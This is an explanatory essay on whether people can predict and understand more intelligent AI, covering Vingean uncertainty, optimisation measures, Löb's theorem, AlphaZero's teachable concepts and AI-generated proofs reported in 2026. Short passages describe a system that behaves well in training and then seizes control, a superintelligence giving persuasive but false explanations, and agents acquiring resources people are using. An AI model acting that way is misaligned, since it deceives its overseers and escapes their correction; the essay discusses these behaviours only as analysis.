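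Outside board games, knowing the right action is often not enough to carry it out. Almost nobody watching a weightlifter could lift the bar, even though they all know which way it will move. Similarly, a machine that succeeded because it had more laboratories than anyone else might be quite easy to predict and still impossible to match. In noughts and crosses, an attentive adult already plays perfectly, so a more intelligent opponent has no better moves to surprise them with.

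### Uncertain moves and a predictable result

Deep Blue's programmers gave up the ability to foresee its moves when they built a program that played chess better than they did. They still knew that it would steer towards positions it rated highly, and so towards a win. Arbital uses the term "Vingean uncertainty" for being unsure which actions a more capable agent will take while being fairly sure of their outcome. How sure the programmers could be of a win depended on the opponent, and they could have been certain that Deep Blue would beat an average club player. But it lost its 1996 match against Kasparov, and in 1997 it won two games, lost one and drew three, so they could not have been certain that it would beat him.

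Vingean uncertainty combines a wide probability distribution over actions with a narrow one over outcomes. The usual measure of width is entropy:

*H* = −Σ *p* × log₂ *p*, summed over all the possibilities

A fair coin toss has one bit of entropy, or uncertainty. Suppose Deep Blue has 32 legal moves on each turn against the club player, and an onlooker who barely knows the rules thinks they are all equally likely. She has 5 bits of uncertainty about each move, and 200 bits about the 40 moves Deep Blue makes in the game. If she gives Deep Blue a 98% chance of winning, 1.5% of drawing and 0.5% of losing, she has only 0.16 bits of uncertainty about the result.

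One might expect her belief about the result to follow from her beliefs about the moves. Arbital uses an imaginary program called RandomBlue to show that it doesn't. RandomBlue picks each move at random, using the onlooker's own probabilities for Deep Blue's move in that position. On every turn her forecast for the two programs is identical, yet she expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. For either program:

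*P*(win) = Σ *P*(move) × *P*(win, given that this program chose the move)

The first factor is the same for both, but the second differs because Deep Blue's choice of a move is evidence that the move is good. So if Deep Blue makes a move that a better-informed onlooker had thought very unlikely, she should expect it to do even better than she previously expected, since the move probably has a strength that she missed. If RandomBlue makes the same move, it is probably a blunder.

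*Vingean agency* points out that this uncertainty disappears when one analyses agents from the perspective of a logically omniscient observer. Such an observer would, for example, instantly know every logical consequence of the rules of chess. Unpredictability in this sense depends on the observer as well as the agent, so a machine could be unpredictable to an unaided person but fairly predictable to a team with good tools.

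Yudkowsky's essay *Belief in Intelligence* (2008) describes a friend driving him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He cannot predict which way the car will turn at any junction, but he is confident that it will reach the airport. In a later discussion of the essay, *Seq Rerun Belief in Intelligence*, a commenter objects that coins behave in the same way without being intelligent. Nobody can predict a single toss, yet the share of heads in 1,000 tosses will almost certainly lie between 45% and 55%. Unlike the coins, however, the friend can correct for interference. If roadworks close a street, the friend takes another one and still reaches the airport, whereas if somebody turns over a hundred of the heads, the remaining tosses don't compensate.

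### Measuring optimisation in bits

Yudkowsky has proposed a way to state how narrow a target an agent can hit. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), he starts from the agent's ranking of all possible outcomes and counts how many of them rank at least as high as the one it reached:

optimisation in bits = −log₂ (outcomes ranked at least as high as the one reached / all outcomes)

Suppose a machine controls ten on/off switches and ranks all 2^10 = 1,024 possible settings from best to worst, without ties.

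| Setting reached | Share ranked at least as high | Optimisation |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 1/1,024 | 10 bits |
| 4th best | 4/1,024 | 8 bits |
| 32nd best | 32/1,024 | 5 bits |
| 512th best | 512/1,024 | 1 bit |
| Worst | 1,024/1,024 | 0 bits |

Each additional bit halves the size of the target. An observer who knows the ranking and expects at least 8 bits can predict that the machine will end up at one of four settings out of 1,024. She may still have no idea which of the 3,628,800 possible orders it will set the switches in.

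The measure has several weaknesses as a scale of ability. It depends on the list of outcomes, so adding 1,024 settings to the bottom of the ranking would raise every score in the table by one bit. It also assumes that all outcomes would be equally likely without an agent. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* uses a default distribution, which describes what would happen if the agent did nothing. If the best setting would occur by itself half the time, reaching it is then worth one bit instead of ten. Bits also don't measure value. *How to measure optimisation power* gives the example of a problem in which half of all solutions score at least 0.99 out of 1. One bit is enough to reach that half, and a hundred more can raise the score by at most 0.01.

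### What it takes to predict an outcome

Yudkowsky could predict that he would arrive at the airport because he knew that his friend wanted him to catch the flight, planned well and knew the city. He also assumed that the friend would use the roads. In general, predicting an outcome this way requires knowing the agent's goal and its possible moves, and having evidence that the agent is capable in the domain.

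Evidence of an agent's capability is nearly useless for predicting the outcome if the observer doesn't know the agent's goal. If the friend might be driving to a surprise party, his knowledge of the city makes him more likely to arrive on time, but the passenger still can't tell where he is going. In the switch example, an observer who thinks every ranking of the 1,024 settings is equally likely must give each setting the same probability, even if she is certain that the machine will reach the one it ranks first.

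An observer can try to infer an agent's goal from what it has done so far. But if the observer chooses the goal afterwards, any result looks like a success, as *draft introduction to optimization* acknowledges. Any particular sequence of thirty coin tosses has a probability of less than one in a billion, and one could say that somebody wanted exactly that sequence. Yudkowsky answers that a supposed goal is justified only if it shortens the observer's description of events. Stating the full sequence as the goal takes as much space as recording the tosses, so it explains nothing. The goal "takes people to the airport" is short and lets the observer correctly predict a driver's next fifty trips.

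This method assumes that the agent isn't choosing its behaviour to mislead the observer. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of problems in the theory of agents, mentions Bostrom's scenario of a system that behaves as intended during training and plans to take control afterwards. The system's behaviour during training would fit a harmless goal and a harmful one equally well. A chimpanzee that trusts the person with the banana can also mistake a harmful goal for a harmless one, and so can a human employer.

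An observer who doesn't know which moves are possible may correctly predict the result but be badly wrong about how the agent will achieve it. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes an experiment in which Bird and Layzell had a computer evolve a circuit to produce an oscillating signal. The evolved circuit used the tracks on its circuit board as a radio to pick up and amplify signals from nearby computers. An observer could have correctly predicted the oscillating signal but wrongly expected a working oscillator to produce it. The evolutionary program was much less intelligent than its makers, but it surprised them because it was searching among physical effects they hadn't considered.

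Knowing a more intelligent agent's goal lets us predict with confidence only the outcomes that the goal specifies. Someone who is sure that Deep Blue will win a chess game still can't say whether its queen will survive. For people living alongside a powerful machine, the outcomes its goal leaves open may matter more than whether it achieves the goal. They might correctly predict that it would produce a great deal of electricity but have no idea what it would do to the rivers.

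Evidence that an agent is capable in a domain has to come from that domain, or from abilities known to correlate with the ones it requires. Deep Blue's chess record would not have justified betting on it at Go. Skill also has to make a difference in the domain. As a commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* notes, intelligence does not help at a fair roulette wheel and helps only a little at blackjack. Systems of intermediate ability may be the hardest to predict, since they are too complicated to follow step by step and too unreliable to be counted on to succeed. A commenter on Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* complains that the article switches between treating extremely powerful agents and treating these intermediate systems as the main problem. The commenter wants methods of control that work across a wide range of abilities.

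A superintelligence would by definition be capable in virtually all domains of interest, which meets the third requirement. The definition does not specify its goal or the set of possible moves.

### Options that the weaker party has no concepts for

Yudkowsky calls an agent "cognitively uncontainable" in a domain if people can't hold all its possible strategies in mind or make sharp predictions about what it can and cannot do. To a novice, a strong chess program is uncontainable in chess, because the novice cannot imagine everything it might do on the board, but containable in the wider world, because the novice knows it won't reach out and knock the board over. A domain can also turn out to be larger than it looked. *Cognitive uncontainability* (Yudkowsky, 2015) gives the example of a perfect player of noughts and crosses, which can only draw against someone who knows the game unless it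 gets onto the internet and pays a bystander $20,000 to punch the opponent.

A stronger form arises when the agent uses facts that the observer doesn't know. People in the 11th century who wanted a cooler house would have understood the idea of running river water over the walls. They would not have recognised a drawing of an air conditioner as a solution, because they did not know how a fluid absorbs heat when it evaporates and releases it when compressed. According to Arbital, this situation is likely in "rich" domains, where further search keeps turning up better solutions. Noughts and crosses is not rich, because one can work through every possible game. A problem with one good answer among countless equally bad ones is not rich either, because the bad answers give no clue to the good one.

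The air conditioner is good evidence that a capable agent can have options nobody else would recognise. It is weak evidence about more intelligent minds, because people in the 11th and 21st centuries have the same kind of brain and differ in the knowledge their cultures have accumulated. An 11th-century smith brought to the present could learn how refrigeration works. The example therefore suggests that predicting such options is hard, but it does not show that the difficulty is permanent.

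In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer looks for a case that no course could fix. Nobody can give an example of an option that no human could think of, so he puts humans in the place of the more intelligent agent and supposes that ants have somehow made humans serve them. The humans are supposed to do what the ants would want, in terms of the ants' own concepts. He describes how this might turn out in a series of fictional memoirs by the humans.

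In the first memoir, the humans build bridges for the ant colonies and spear anteaters. They never study anything else, so when a disease kills the ants they don't know what to do. In the second, the humans are free to act as they like and get satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they farm millions of anteaters, release them beside the colonies and then kill them. The ants could not have foreseen this, and they could not understand an anteater farm even if the humans tried to explain it. In further memoirs, the humans' actions are restricted. Humans who may only pass on information can tell the ants where food is but can't explain infection. Humans who may only do things that ants would recognise can lead a sick ant away from its colony but may not develop a drug against the fungus.

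The second memoir shows that a correct prediction may be of little use. Ants that knew the humans' goal could have correctly predicted that many anteaters would die. The later memoirs show the drawback of the restrictions, since a rule that limits humans to actions ants can recognise prevents both the farm and the drug.

Conitzer concedes that the analogy is "very much broken" as an account of how such an arrangement could arise, because ants could never bring it about and AI is a human creation. He thinks this doesn't matter because he is asking what the arrangement would look like once it existed. It matters more for the opacity claim, which is about what the weaker party can know. He doubts that people could follow a superintelligence's reasoning even with effort and help, because physicists still have no good intuitive understanding of quantum mechanics after a century. But physicists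 predict the results of quantum experiments extremely well, so his example suggests that people can predict something without understanding it intuitively.

People, unlike ants, can also allow for options they don't know about. An engineer can add "some method I haven't thought of" to a list of ways a bank vault might fail, give it a probability of 20% and keep less money in the vault. This helps the engineer decide how much to risk, but it hardly helps prevent a particular attack, because the engineer still doesn't know where to put the guards.

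### What an observer can still use

Some predictions about an agent do not require a list of its possible moves. For example, a machine in London cannot react to an event in Sydney in less than 41 milliseconds, the time light would take to travel straight through the Earth. This limit follows from the speed of light and the size of the planet, so it holds for every method, including those that nobody has invented. An engineer who considered only cables might set the limit at 57 milliseconds, the time light takes to cover the roughly 17,000 kilometres over the surface, but no known law of physics rules out a signal through the Earth. Arbital discusses how well people in the 10th century could have set an upper limit on 20th-century technology. They would have done badly, but they had no tested theory of light or energy. A greater problem today is that most physical limits are very generous.

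Game theory can guarantee a player a certain average result against an opponent of any ability. In rock, paper, scissors, a player who chooses each option with a probability of one third wins, draws and loses equally often on average, whatever the opponent does. Even a superintelligence would only break even on average against a player who used fair dice to choose this way. The guarantee fails if the opponent can see the dice, bribe the referee or do anything else that the rules leave out.

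Economics offers predictions about agents that pursue a goal efficiently. A buyer who wants a part as cheaply as possible won't pay $10 for it when the same part costs $8 next door, and the seller can predict this without being smarter than the buyer. In Arbital's terms, an efficient agent never makes a mistake that an observer can predict, and it can use any tactic that a human can think of. An observer can therefore expect the agent to do at least as well as the observer's own best plan would. If a passenger can find a route to the airport that takes 40 minutes, an efficient driver in a hurry will take 40 minutes or less. The passenger has to know the driver's goal to predict this, and can't tell from the prediction how much faster the driver might be.

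An observer who doesn't know an agent's goal can still ask what would be useful for almost any goal. Soares and Fallenstein argue that more resources help with nearly all goals, so a superintelligent agent would by default have an incentive to acquire resources that people are using. In an Arbital thought experiment, people find a giant alien machine of unknown purpose. They could infer from its superconducting cables that its builders wanted to move electricity efficiently, whatever the electricity was for. In the example of the switches, suppose that one switch connects the machine to more power and that 90% of the rankings the observer considers plausible favour turning it on. She can then predict with 90% confidence that it will be turned on, even if she knows nothing about how the other nine will be set. How far such predictions apply to real systems depends on whether more resources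 would serve their goals. For example, a program that answers one question and then stops would gain little from extra resources.

### Trusting a successor that one cannot simulate

A machine that designs a more intelligent successor is in the position of Deep Blue's programmers. Soares and Fallenstein point out that it can't check what the successor would do in every situation, because if it could, the successor would be no smarter. They call reasoning about such a successor Vingean reflection. People do something similar whenever they rely on their own future thinking. Demski and Garrabrant describe a traveller who plans a route through a new city but not each footstep. Arbital's *Vingean reflection* gives the example of a chess player who decides to think for another minute, trusting thoughts she can't yet predict.

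This kind of trust becomes difficult for a reasoner that demands proof. Suppose a parent program believes only what it can prove from a fixed set of axioms, and it builds a successor that carries out a plan only after proving from the same axioms that the plan is safe. The parent would like to argue that, since the successor acts only on plans with a proof of safety, its plans will be safe. To do so it has to get from "there is a proof that this plan is safe" to "this plan is safe". The step looks harmless, but it runs into a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. With □*P* for "*P* is provable", the theorem is:

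□(□*P* → *P*) → □*P*

If the axioms prove "if *P* is provable, then *P* is true", then they also prove *P* itself. A parent that could take the step for every statement could prove every statement, including "0 = 1" and "this disastrous plan is safe", so its axioms would be inconsistent. If the axioms are consistent, the parent can take the step only for plans that it could already prove safe by itself, and it built the successor to avoid having to prove them.

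An agent that trusts its future self without demanding a reason has a different problem. It may put off a task forever because it always trusts itself to do the task later. Demski and Garrabrant wrote in 2019 that the known ways of avoiding both problems worked only for limited kinds of agent, such as those that aim for a good enough result rather than the best one.

The obstacle concerns proof, and people seldom ask for proof before they delegate. A patient lets a surgeon operate because of the surgeon's training and record. Soares and Fallenstein accept that practical machines would also have to reason with probabilities, but report that many of the same obstacles arise in early attempts at a probabilistic logic. Löb's theorem thus rules out one kind of certainty about a smarter successor, but not well-supported predictions about what the successor will achieve.

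### Theories of machines

Chimpanzees can predict people to some extent. They learn when a keeper brings food, and they had some success at judging gaze and intentions in the tests by Herrmann and colleagues. But no chimpanzee has stated a theory of what humans want and worked out what follows from it. Humans regularly do this with machines. Deep Blue's programmers knew how it searched through possible continuations and scored the resulting positions, so they could conclude that it would try to win even in new positions. In this respect, people are much better placed to predict a superintelligence than chimpanzees are to predict people.

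A defender of the opacity claim can reply that such a theory helps only if the goal is known. Deep Blue's programmers knew its goal because they had written it into the program. An onlooker who understood every detail of its search, but didn't know whether its operators had set it to win or to lose, could only give even odds on the result. Any goals a current language model has come out of its training, without its developers having written them down.

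## Understanding what a more intelligent agent does

People can ask a machine to explain what it is doing, which no chimpanzee can ask of a human. They might learn things from the answer that they could not predict, including what the machine is trying to achieve, but only if they could follow it. The opacity claim is that they could not, because a superintelligence's reasoning would be as far beyond them as a proof or a tax law is beyond a chimpanzee. Vinge made a weaker claim when he answered his critics, predicting that superhuman intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past".

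### Whether an explanation can be beyond people

The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people can understand anything that has an explanation. His argument rests on what he calls universality. Roman numerals need new symbols for ever larger numbers, but ten digits and a rule about their position are enough to write any whole number. An adding machine can only add, whereas a computer can run any program if it has enough time and memory. Deutsch thinks human thought is universal in the same way, because people can invent and criticise explanations of every sort. In his view, a more intelligent mind could be faster or remember more, but people could use computers to make up the difference, and it could not have a kind of understanding that people lack.

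In a 1998 email exchange, Damien Sullivan made a version of the argument about computation. He appealed to the Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a very simple idealised computer can carry out any step-by-step calculation. A person with enough paper and patience could do the same, so a person could also carry out every step an AI program takes. In *Incomprehensible Minds*, Hanson (1998) agreed with the conclusion. He wrote that if a superintelligence were as incomprehensible to people as people are to ants, that would suggest a terrible failing of the sciences of mind.

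But people can carry out the steps without understanding them. A clerk who did a language model's billions of multiplications by hand would eventually reach its answer to a question about contract law without learning any law. The Church–Turing thesis implies that people could reproduce a machine's reasoning, but it doesn't settle whether they would understand it.

In his contribution to *Comments on Vinge's Singularity* (1998), Hanson argues that whether one mind can understand another's general nature depends mainly on whether it can think abstractly at all and on how much it knows about minds. Theories of language, logic and computation all distinguish sharply between general systems, which can express a wide range of claims, and much more restricted ones. Humans are general in this sense, while goldfish are not. Hanson accepts that the best account of future minds may need concepts nobody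 has yet developed, but he sees little reason to think those concepts couldn't be explained to people.

The writer Ramez Naam, whom Vinding quotes, considers an extreme case, a computer built around an entire star. Physics limits how much it could compute during the star's lifetime and how quickly it could exchange messages with a similar computer around another star. Game theory and evolutionary theory suggest that patterns of information inside it would compete for its finite resources. No chimpanzee knows anything comparable about human cities. Yet Naam's statements would be true whatever the computer was doing, so we could know all of them without having any idea what it was computing.

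The philosopher Colin McGinn took the opposite view in 1989. He called a mind "cognitively closed" to a theory if its ways of forming concepts cannot extend to understanding that theory. A monkey may be able to grasp what a rat cannot, and he saw no reason why humans should be the first animals without such limits. He thought humans might be closed to the explanation of how the brain produces consciousness. People know their experiences through introspection and brains through the senses, and he argued that neither introspection nor the senses can reveal the link between them. The linguist Noam Chomsky similarly distinguishes problems, which human minds are equipped to solve, from mysteries, which are beyond them. In his example, rats can learn many mazes but not one in which the correct turns follow the prime numbers.

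Deutsch's numerals also show how a system can look universal to its users when it isn't. Ten digits are enough to write every whole number but not one half. People who had never thought of fractions wouldn't have noticed anything missing, and people today cannot list the concepts they are unable to form. But people did notice the need for fractions and added a way to write them, while no rat has worked out what it lacks in the maze. The difficulty for McGinn's side is that an unsolvable problem looks exactly like an unsolved one. More intelligent machines might eventually provide a test. No machine has produced a correct theory of consciousness, but if one did and experts still couldn't grasp it after decades of study, that would be good evidence for closure.

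### A proof too long to read

Even if Deutsch is right, people have limited memories and die. On November 20th, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. He published the proof only as computer code, which runs to 17.4 million lines in 175,187 files, according to Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann*. Alpöge first said a written version would be over 250,000 pages long, but later called that figure a joke. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) gives the real figure as 60,000.

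A mathematician who read five of those pages on each of 250 working days a year would take 48 years to finish, and by then she would probably have forgotten the beginning, even if she could follow every step. She could understand the proof in Deutsch's sense, but not in practice within her career.

However, the first proof found is seldom the shortest. Alpöge expects most of his proof to turn out unnecessary. In October, OpenAI had published a 49-page proof of a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. According to Superinteressante, the mathematician Maksym Radziwiłł said a few weeks later that he had condensed the argument to half a page.

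A provable statement might not have a short proof. Suppose a formula could take the length of any provable statement and give a limit on the length of its shortest proof. A computer could then decide whether a statement was provable by trying every possible proof up to that limit. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can decide this in general, so no such formula can exist. Whatever limit anyone calculates, some short statements have only longer proofs. This doesn't tell us whether any theorem people care about is among them. A superintelligence would face the same problem, though it would have a much longer working life and a better memory.

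Head Topics' *AIによるリーマン予想証明の可能性と人間的理解のジレンマ* summarises interviews in which the mathematician Daniel Litt gives two reasons why people might fail to understand a machine's proof. Its author may have explained it badly, or it may be too complex for anyone to get through in a lifetime. A better explanation would solve only the first problem, and it can be hard for readers to tell which problem they face.

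### Why checking can be easy

Finding the two prime factors of 8,633 by trying the primes in order, starting with 2, takes 24 attempts, but confirming that they are 89 and 97 takes one multiplication. The difference grows enormously with larger numbers, so a person who could never have found the factors may still be able to check them.

Proofs can have the same property. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, gives the definition that David Hilbert devised about a hundred years ago. A proof is a list of statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows from two earlier statements of the form "A" and "if A, then B". For example:

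1. Today is Monday.
2. If today is Monday, the museum is shut.
3. The museum is shut.

To check line 3, a computer looks for two earlier lines, X and "if X, then line 3". It only compares strings of symbols, so the check requires no knowledge of museums, and the computer can check millions of lines the same way.

Mathematicians now do this mostly in Lean, a programming language that can also express proofs. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a small piece of code called the kernel checks every step, and that several versions of it exist in different programming languages. A bug in one is unlikely to occur in the others. Although nobody had read Alpöge's proof, the organisation that develops Lean said the day after his announcement that it had run his code and had "full confidence" in the proof.

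People needed such help before machines could prove anything difficult. Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres, combined hundreds of pages of reasoning with long computer calculations. The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* reports that after years of review the journal's referees could not certify the proof as a whole, so Hales looked for a way to have a computer check it.

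A successful check shows that the formal statement follows from the axioms. People still have to confirm that the formal statement is the one they intended, and for the Riemann hypothesis they could compare it with a definition that experts had already reviewed. They also have to make sure they are studying the proof the computer checked. OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, as both a paper and Lean code. Anders Hansen's team at Cambridge then found that the two did not correspond, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. Mathematicians who worked through the paper to learn why the theorem is true could have been studying an argument that no computer had verified.

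The mathematician Benjamin Friedman describes another limit in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). He believes results that Lean has verified, but he calls this "basically an appeal to authority" and says he will not know that they are true until he has studied them. Lean is a better authority than most because anyone can rerun the check, but the check doesn't show why a theorem holds. The computer scientist Stan Letovsky compares the situation with software in *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility* (2026). He draws on his doctoral research, for which he analysed what programmers said aloud while they maintained programs. A computer can run a program that nobody understands, but a programmer has to understand it to change it. A mathematician who wants to adapt a proof to a new problem is in much the same position.

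People can be certain that a result is true decades before they understand why. In 1976, mathematicians proved the four-colour theorem, that four colours are enough to keep neighbouring regions distinct on any flat map, by having a computer work through a huge number of cases. Terence Tao, in the interviews summarised by Head Topics, says that a conceptually clear proof is still missing. The computer was not intelligent, so people can fail to understand a result simply because its proof is so long.

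### Plans without a cheap check

Suppose a superintelligence proposes a new pension system and predicts that it will halve poverty among the old within forty years. The proof checker Lean cannot verify this, because nobody has a formal definition of a good pension system and the result depends on births, wages and elections, which don't follow from axioms. Accountants could check the arithmetic. A trial in one town would provide some evidence after a few years, but it could not show the result in year forty or the effect of a whole country changing its saving habits. Voters would have to judge the plan largely by whether they understood why it should work, whereas a reader can accept a checked proof without understanding it.

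A superintelligence could explain a plan, such as a new pension system, but an explanation offers less protection than a proof. The proof checker Lean rejects a false step no matter who wrote it, so a reader can safely accept a checked theorem even from a prover with bad intentions. A superintelligence with an ulterior motive for proposing the pension system could give people an explanation that was clear, persuasive and wrong.

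Many proposals are harder to check than a theorem but easier to check than a pension system. Engineers can test a new battery within months and doctors can test a drug within years, but both tests can miss rare or delayed faults. People who cannot follow a machine's reasoning could therefore use much of its mathematics quite safely, some of its engineering with care, and very little of its advice on government.

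### What AlphaZero taught four grandmasters

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) examines whether AlphaZero had ideas that people lacked and whether people could learn them.

AlphaZero's neural network turns each position into a long list of numbers. Schut and colleagues took a sequence of moves that the program preferred and compared it with sequences it had considered and rejected. They then looked for a small set of numbers whose weighted sum was higher all along the preferred sequence than along the others, and called such a pattern a concept. Suppose each position had only three numbers, and the preferred sequence went through (2, 5, 1) and (3, 6, 1) while a rejected one went through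 (2, 1, 1) and (3, 2, 1). Only the middle number is higher in the preferred sequence, so it may stand for something that AlphaZero was aiming at.

The researchers kept only concepts that passed two tests. First, an earlier version of AlphaZero had to improve faster when trained on examples of the concept than when trained on random positions, which eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. Second, the concept had to fit AlphaZero's games better than those of human grandmasters, which eliminated 27.1% of the remainder and left fewer than 2% of the original candidates.

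Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part. Each first tried to find AlphaZero's moves in puzzles that illustrated three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions, with no explanation in words, and tried new puzzles on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
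| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| **Together** | **13 of 52** | **24 of 51** |

Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved his bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero moved it two squares further, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and only then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king, so White could later give up the queen and still stand better. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards. He called one of its ideas useful but "not natural".

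Schut and colleagues describe their small study as a proof of concept. It had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied unrelated AlphaZero games, so some of the improvement may have come from learning to look for strange moves in general. The puzzles may also have differed in difficulty. The grandmasters saw only ideas that had already proved teachable to another program, so the experiment can't show how many of AlphaZero's ideas a person could learn. Many of the discarded candidates may have been trivial or meaningless rather than too deep for people.

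It does show that a program can be stronger than every human and still use ideas that the best humans can partly learn from a handful of examples. After studying the solutions, four of the best players in the world still missed more than half of the new puzzles.

### Mathematicians and the proofs of 2026

In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. Quanta Magazine reports that mathematicians substantially improved on the result within weeks. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports that researchers took only a week to adapt the proof's main technique and disprove another major conjecture. Adapting a proof's technique is much better evidence of understanding than checking the proof, which a computer can also do.

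October's results were harder to understand. Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI*, on thezvi, that the company had a single model attempt about 4,000 problems and released 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families. The model used an average of three hours of computing per solution. The manuscripts included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems no fast method can do even slightly better than the standard approximations, unless all the problems in a very large class are easy. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof for as long as her husband, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, had known her. In his post *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), Aaronson reports that she thinks the proof introduces a completely new construction. She could therefore recognise what was new in the proof, although neither she nor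 anyone else had thought of it.

Readers struggled with the way the model wrote. On Mastodon, theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes an assessment that most or perhaps all of the papers were hard to read "even by experts". According to the same assessment, one reader asked Claude for a clearer version of the Unique Games proof and got one, which raises the question of why OpenAI hadn't done this itself. The original proof looks like Litt's case of a bad explanation. Superinteressante describes another part of the problem, the lack of what Tao calls the "penumbra" of a proof. A mathematician who has spent months on a problem knows which approaches failed and which steps matter, and includes some of this in the paper. The models' papers contained much less of it.

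In November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published an algorithm for the minimum spanning tree problem, which is to find the set of links with the smallest total weight that connects all the points of a network. Computer scientists had wanted an algorithm for this problem that uses no randomness and whose running time grows only in proportion to the size of the network, and theirs meets both conditions. Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026) quotes their statement that its main ideas were "entirely generated by AI". The three researchers verified, simplified and clarified those ideas themselves. Simplifying an argument requires knowing which parts it can do without, so they had understood it well, even though they had not come up with it.

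Some other proofs have so far been too hard for their readers to understand. OpenAI's model wrote a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, exists as a rigorous mathematical theory. The written proof runs to 1,147 pages. According to the announcement quoted in *Secret Unified Physics Slop*, the proof dates from September 9th, but OpenAI held it back because of its "length and complexity" until a version that a computer could check, written in Lean, was ready on October 16th. As of late November, nobody could explain how the proof of the Riemann hypothesis works.

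Some mathematicians doubt that such a proof gives them what they want. Jordan Ellenberg told the interviewers that a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that nobody could read would not count as a proof for him. Peter Scholze, in an endorsement that *End of Civilization News* reproduces, writes that the goal of mathematical research is human understanding. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, is more optimistic and expects researchers to break a long proof into parts and study them one at a time.

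### A difference in kind or a small gap

Mathematicians have shortened proofs by models that had outdone them and used the main ideas to prove other results, as we would expect from Hanson's argument about abstract thought. No chimpanzee has done either with a human proof. The grandmasters also learned from a model, using examples alone. Both cases suggest that being less intelligent isn't enough to make another mind's work incomprehensible.

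Someone who accepts the animal comparison can answer that the models of 2026 are not superintelligences. They learned mathematics largely from human writing, and they prove theorems that humans stated, in terms that humans defined. AlphaZero learned chess without human games, but chess leaves limited room above the best players. On this view, today's experts are like a bright student with a somewhat brighter teacher, and their success in understanding these systems doesn't show whether humans could understand an agent as far above them as they are above chimpanzees.

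The dates give this answer some support. Mathematicians reused the May result within a week, found the October papers hard to read, and could not follow the November proof at all. But there are only three cases, and they differ in more than the model's ability. Alpöge made no attempt to keep his proof short, and the report that nobody understood it appeared eight days after he released it. If readable versions of the longest proofs appear within a year or two, the trend will look like a result of bad writing. If mathematicians are still stuck in ten years, despite help from models that are good at explaining, the comparison with animals will look better than it does now.

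That help complicates the question, because anyone who reads Claude's version of the Unique Games proof relies on one machine to understand another. Their understanding can still be just as real. Physics students learn relativity from textbooks, though they couldn't have invented it. But they can trust the textbook because many people have compared it with the original theory and with experiments, whereas nobody noticed the mismatch between OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper and its code until Hansen's team looked for it.

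The evidence counts against the strong form of the opacity claim, that people would understand a superintelligence as little as a chimpanzee understands a lecture. People would grasp at least some of what it was doing and could check a good deal of it. But the evidence does not rule out Vinge's milder claim, and a partial grasp may not be enough if people miss the part that harms them.

Hanson also thinks it is a mistake to judge human understanding by what one person can take in. He writes in *Comments on Vinge's Singularity* that humanity as a whole has no limit on the complexity it can handle, even if individuals do, since groups already understand things that none of their members do. A hundred mathematicians who divided up the 60,000 pages could read their shares in about six months. Each would know one part well and have to trust the others about the rest, as the engineers who design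 an airliner already do.

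## Economic growth without more intelligent individuals

Human brains today are much like those of 20,000 years ago, and some groups then may even have had brains 15 to 20% larger than today's average. Since then, humans have gone from stone tools to airliners. Critics of the animal comparison treat this progress as a counterexample, because better brains can explain very little of it.

### Population, output and energy

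*Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.* (De Long, 1998) combines world population figures with estimates of output per head in 1990 dollars.

| Year | Population (millions) | Output per head | World output (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC | 4 | $344 | $1.4 |
| AD 1 | 170 | $404 | $69 |
| 1500 | 425 | $512 | $218 |
| 1800 | 900 | $722 | $650 |
| 1900 | 1,625 | $1,263 | $2,052 |
| 2000 | 6,272 | $6,103 | $38,282 |

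Over these 12,000 years, population grew about 1,600-fold, output per head 18-fold and world output 28,000-fold. Most of the growth came very late. According to Our World in Data's *How has world population growth changed over time?* (2023), population grew by only 0.04% a year on average until 1700 and is now about 8 billion.

The table uses the more cautious of De Long's series, which doesn't account for kinds of goods that did not exist in 1800, such as antibiotics. He estimates that about three-quarters of today's spending goes on such goods. His preferred series therefore multiplies the growth in output per head since 1800 by four, a figure he admits is somewhat arbitrary. In that series, world output has grown about 110,000-fold since 10,000 BC.

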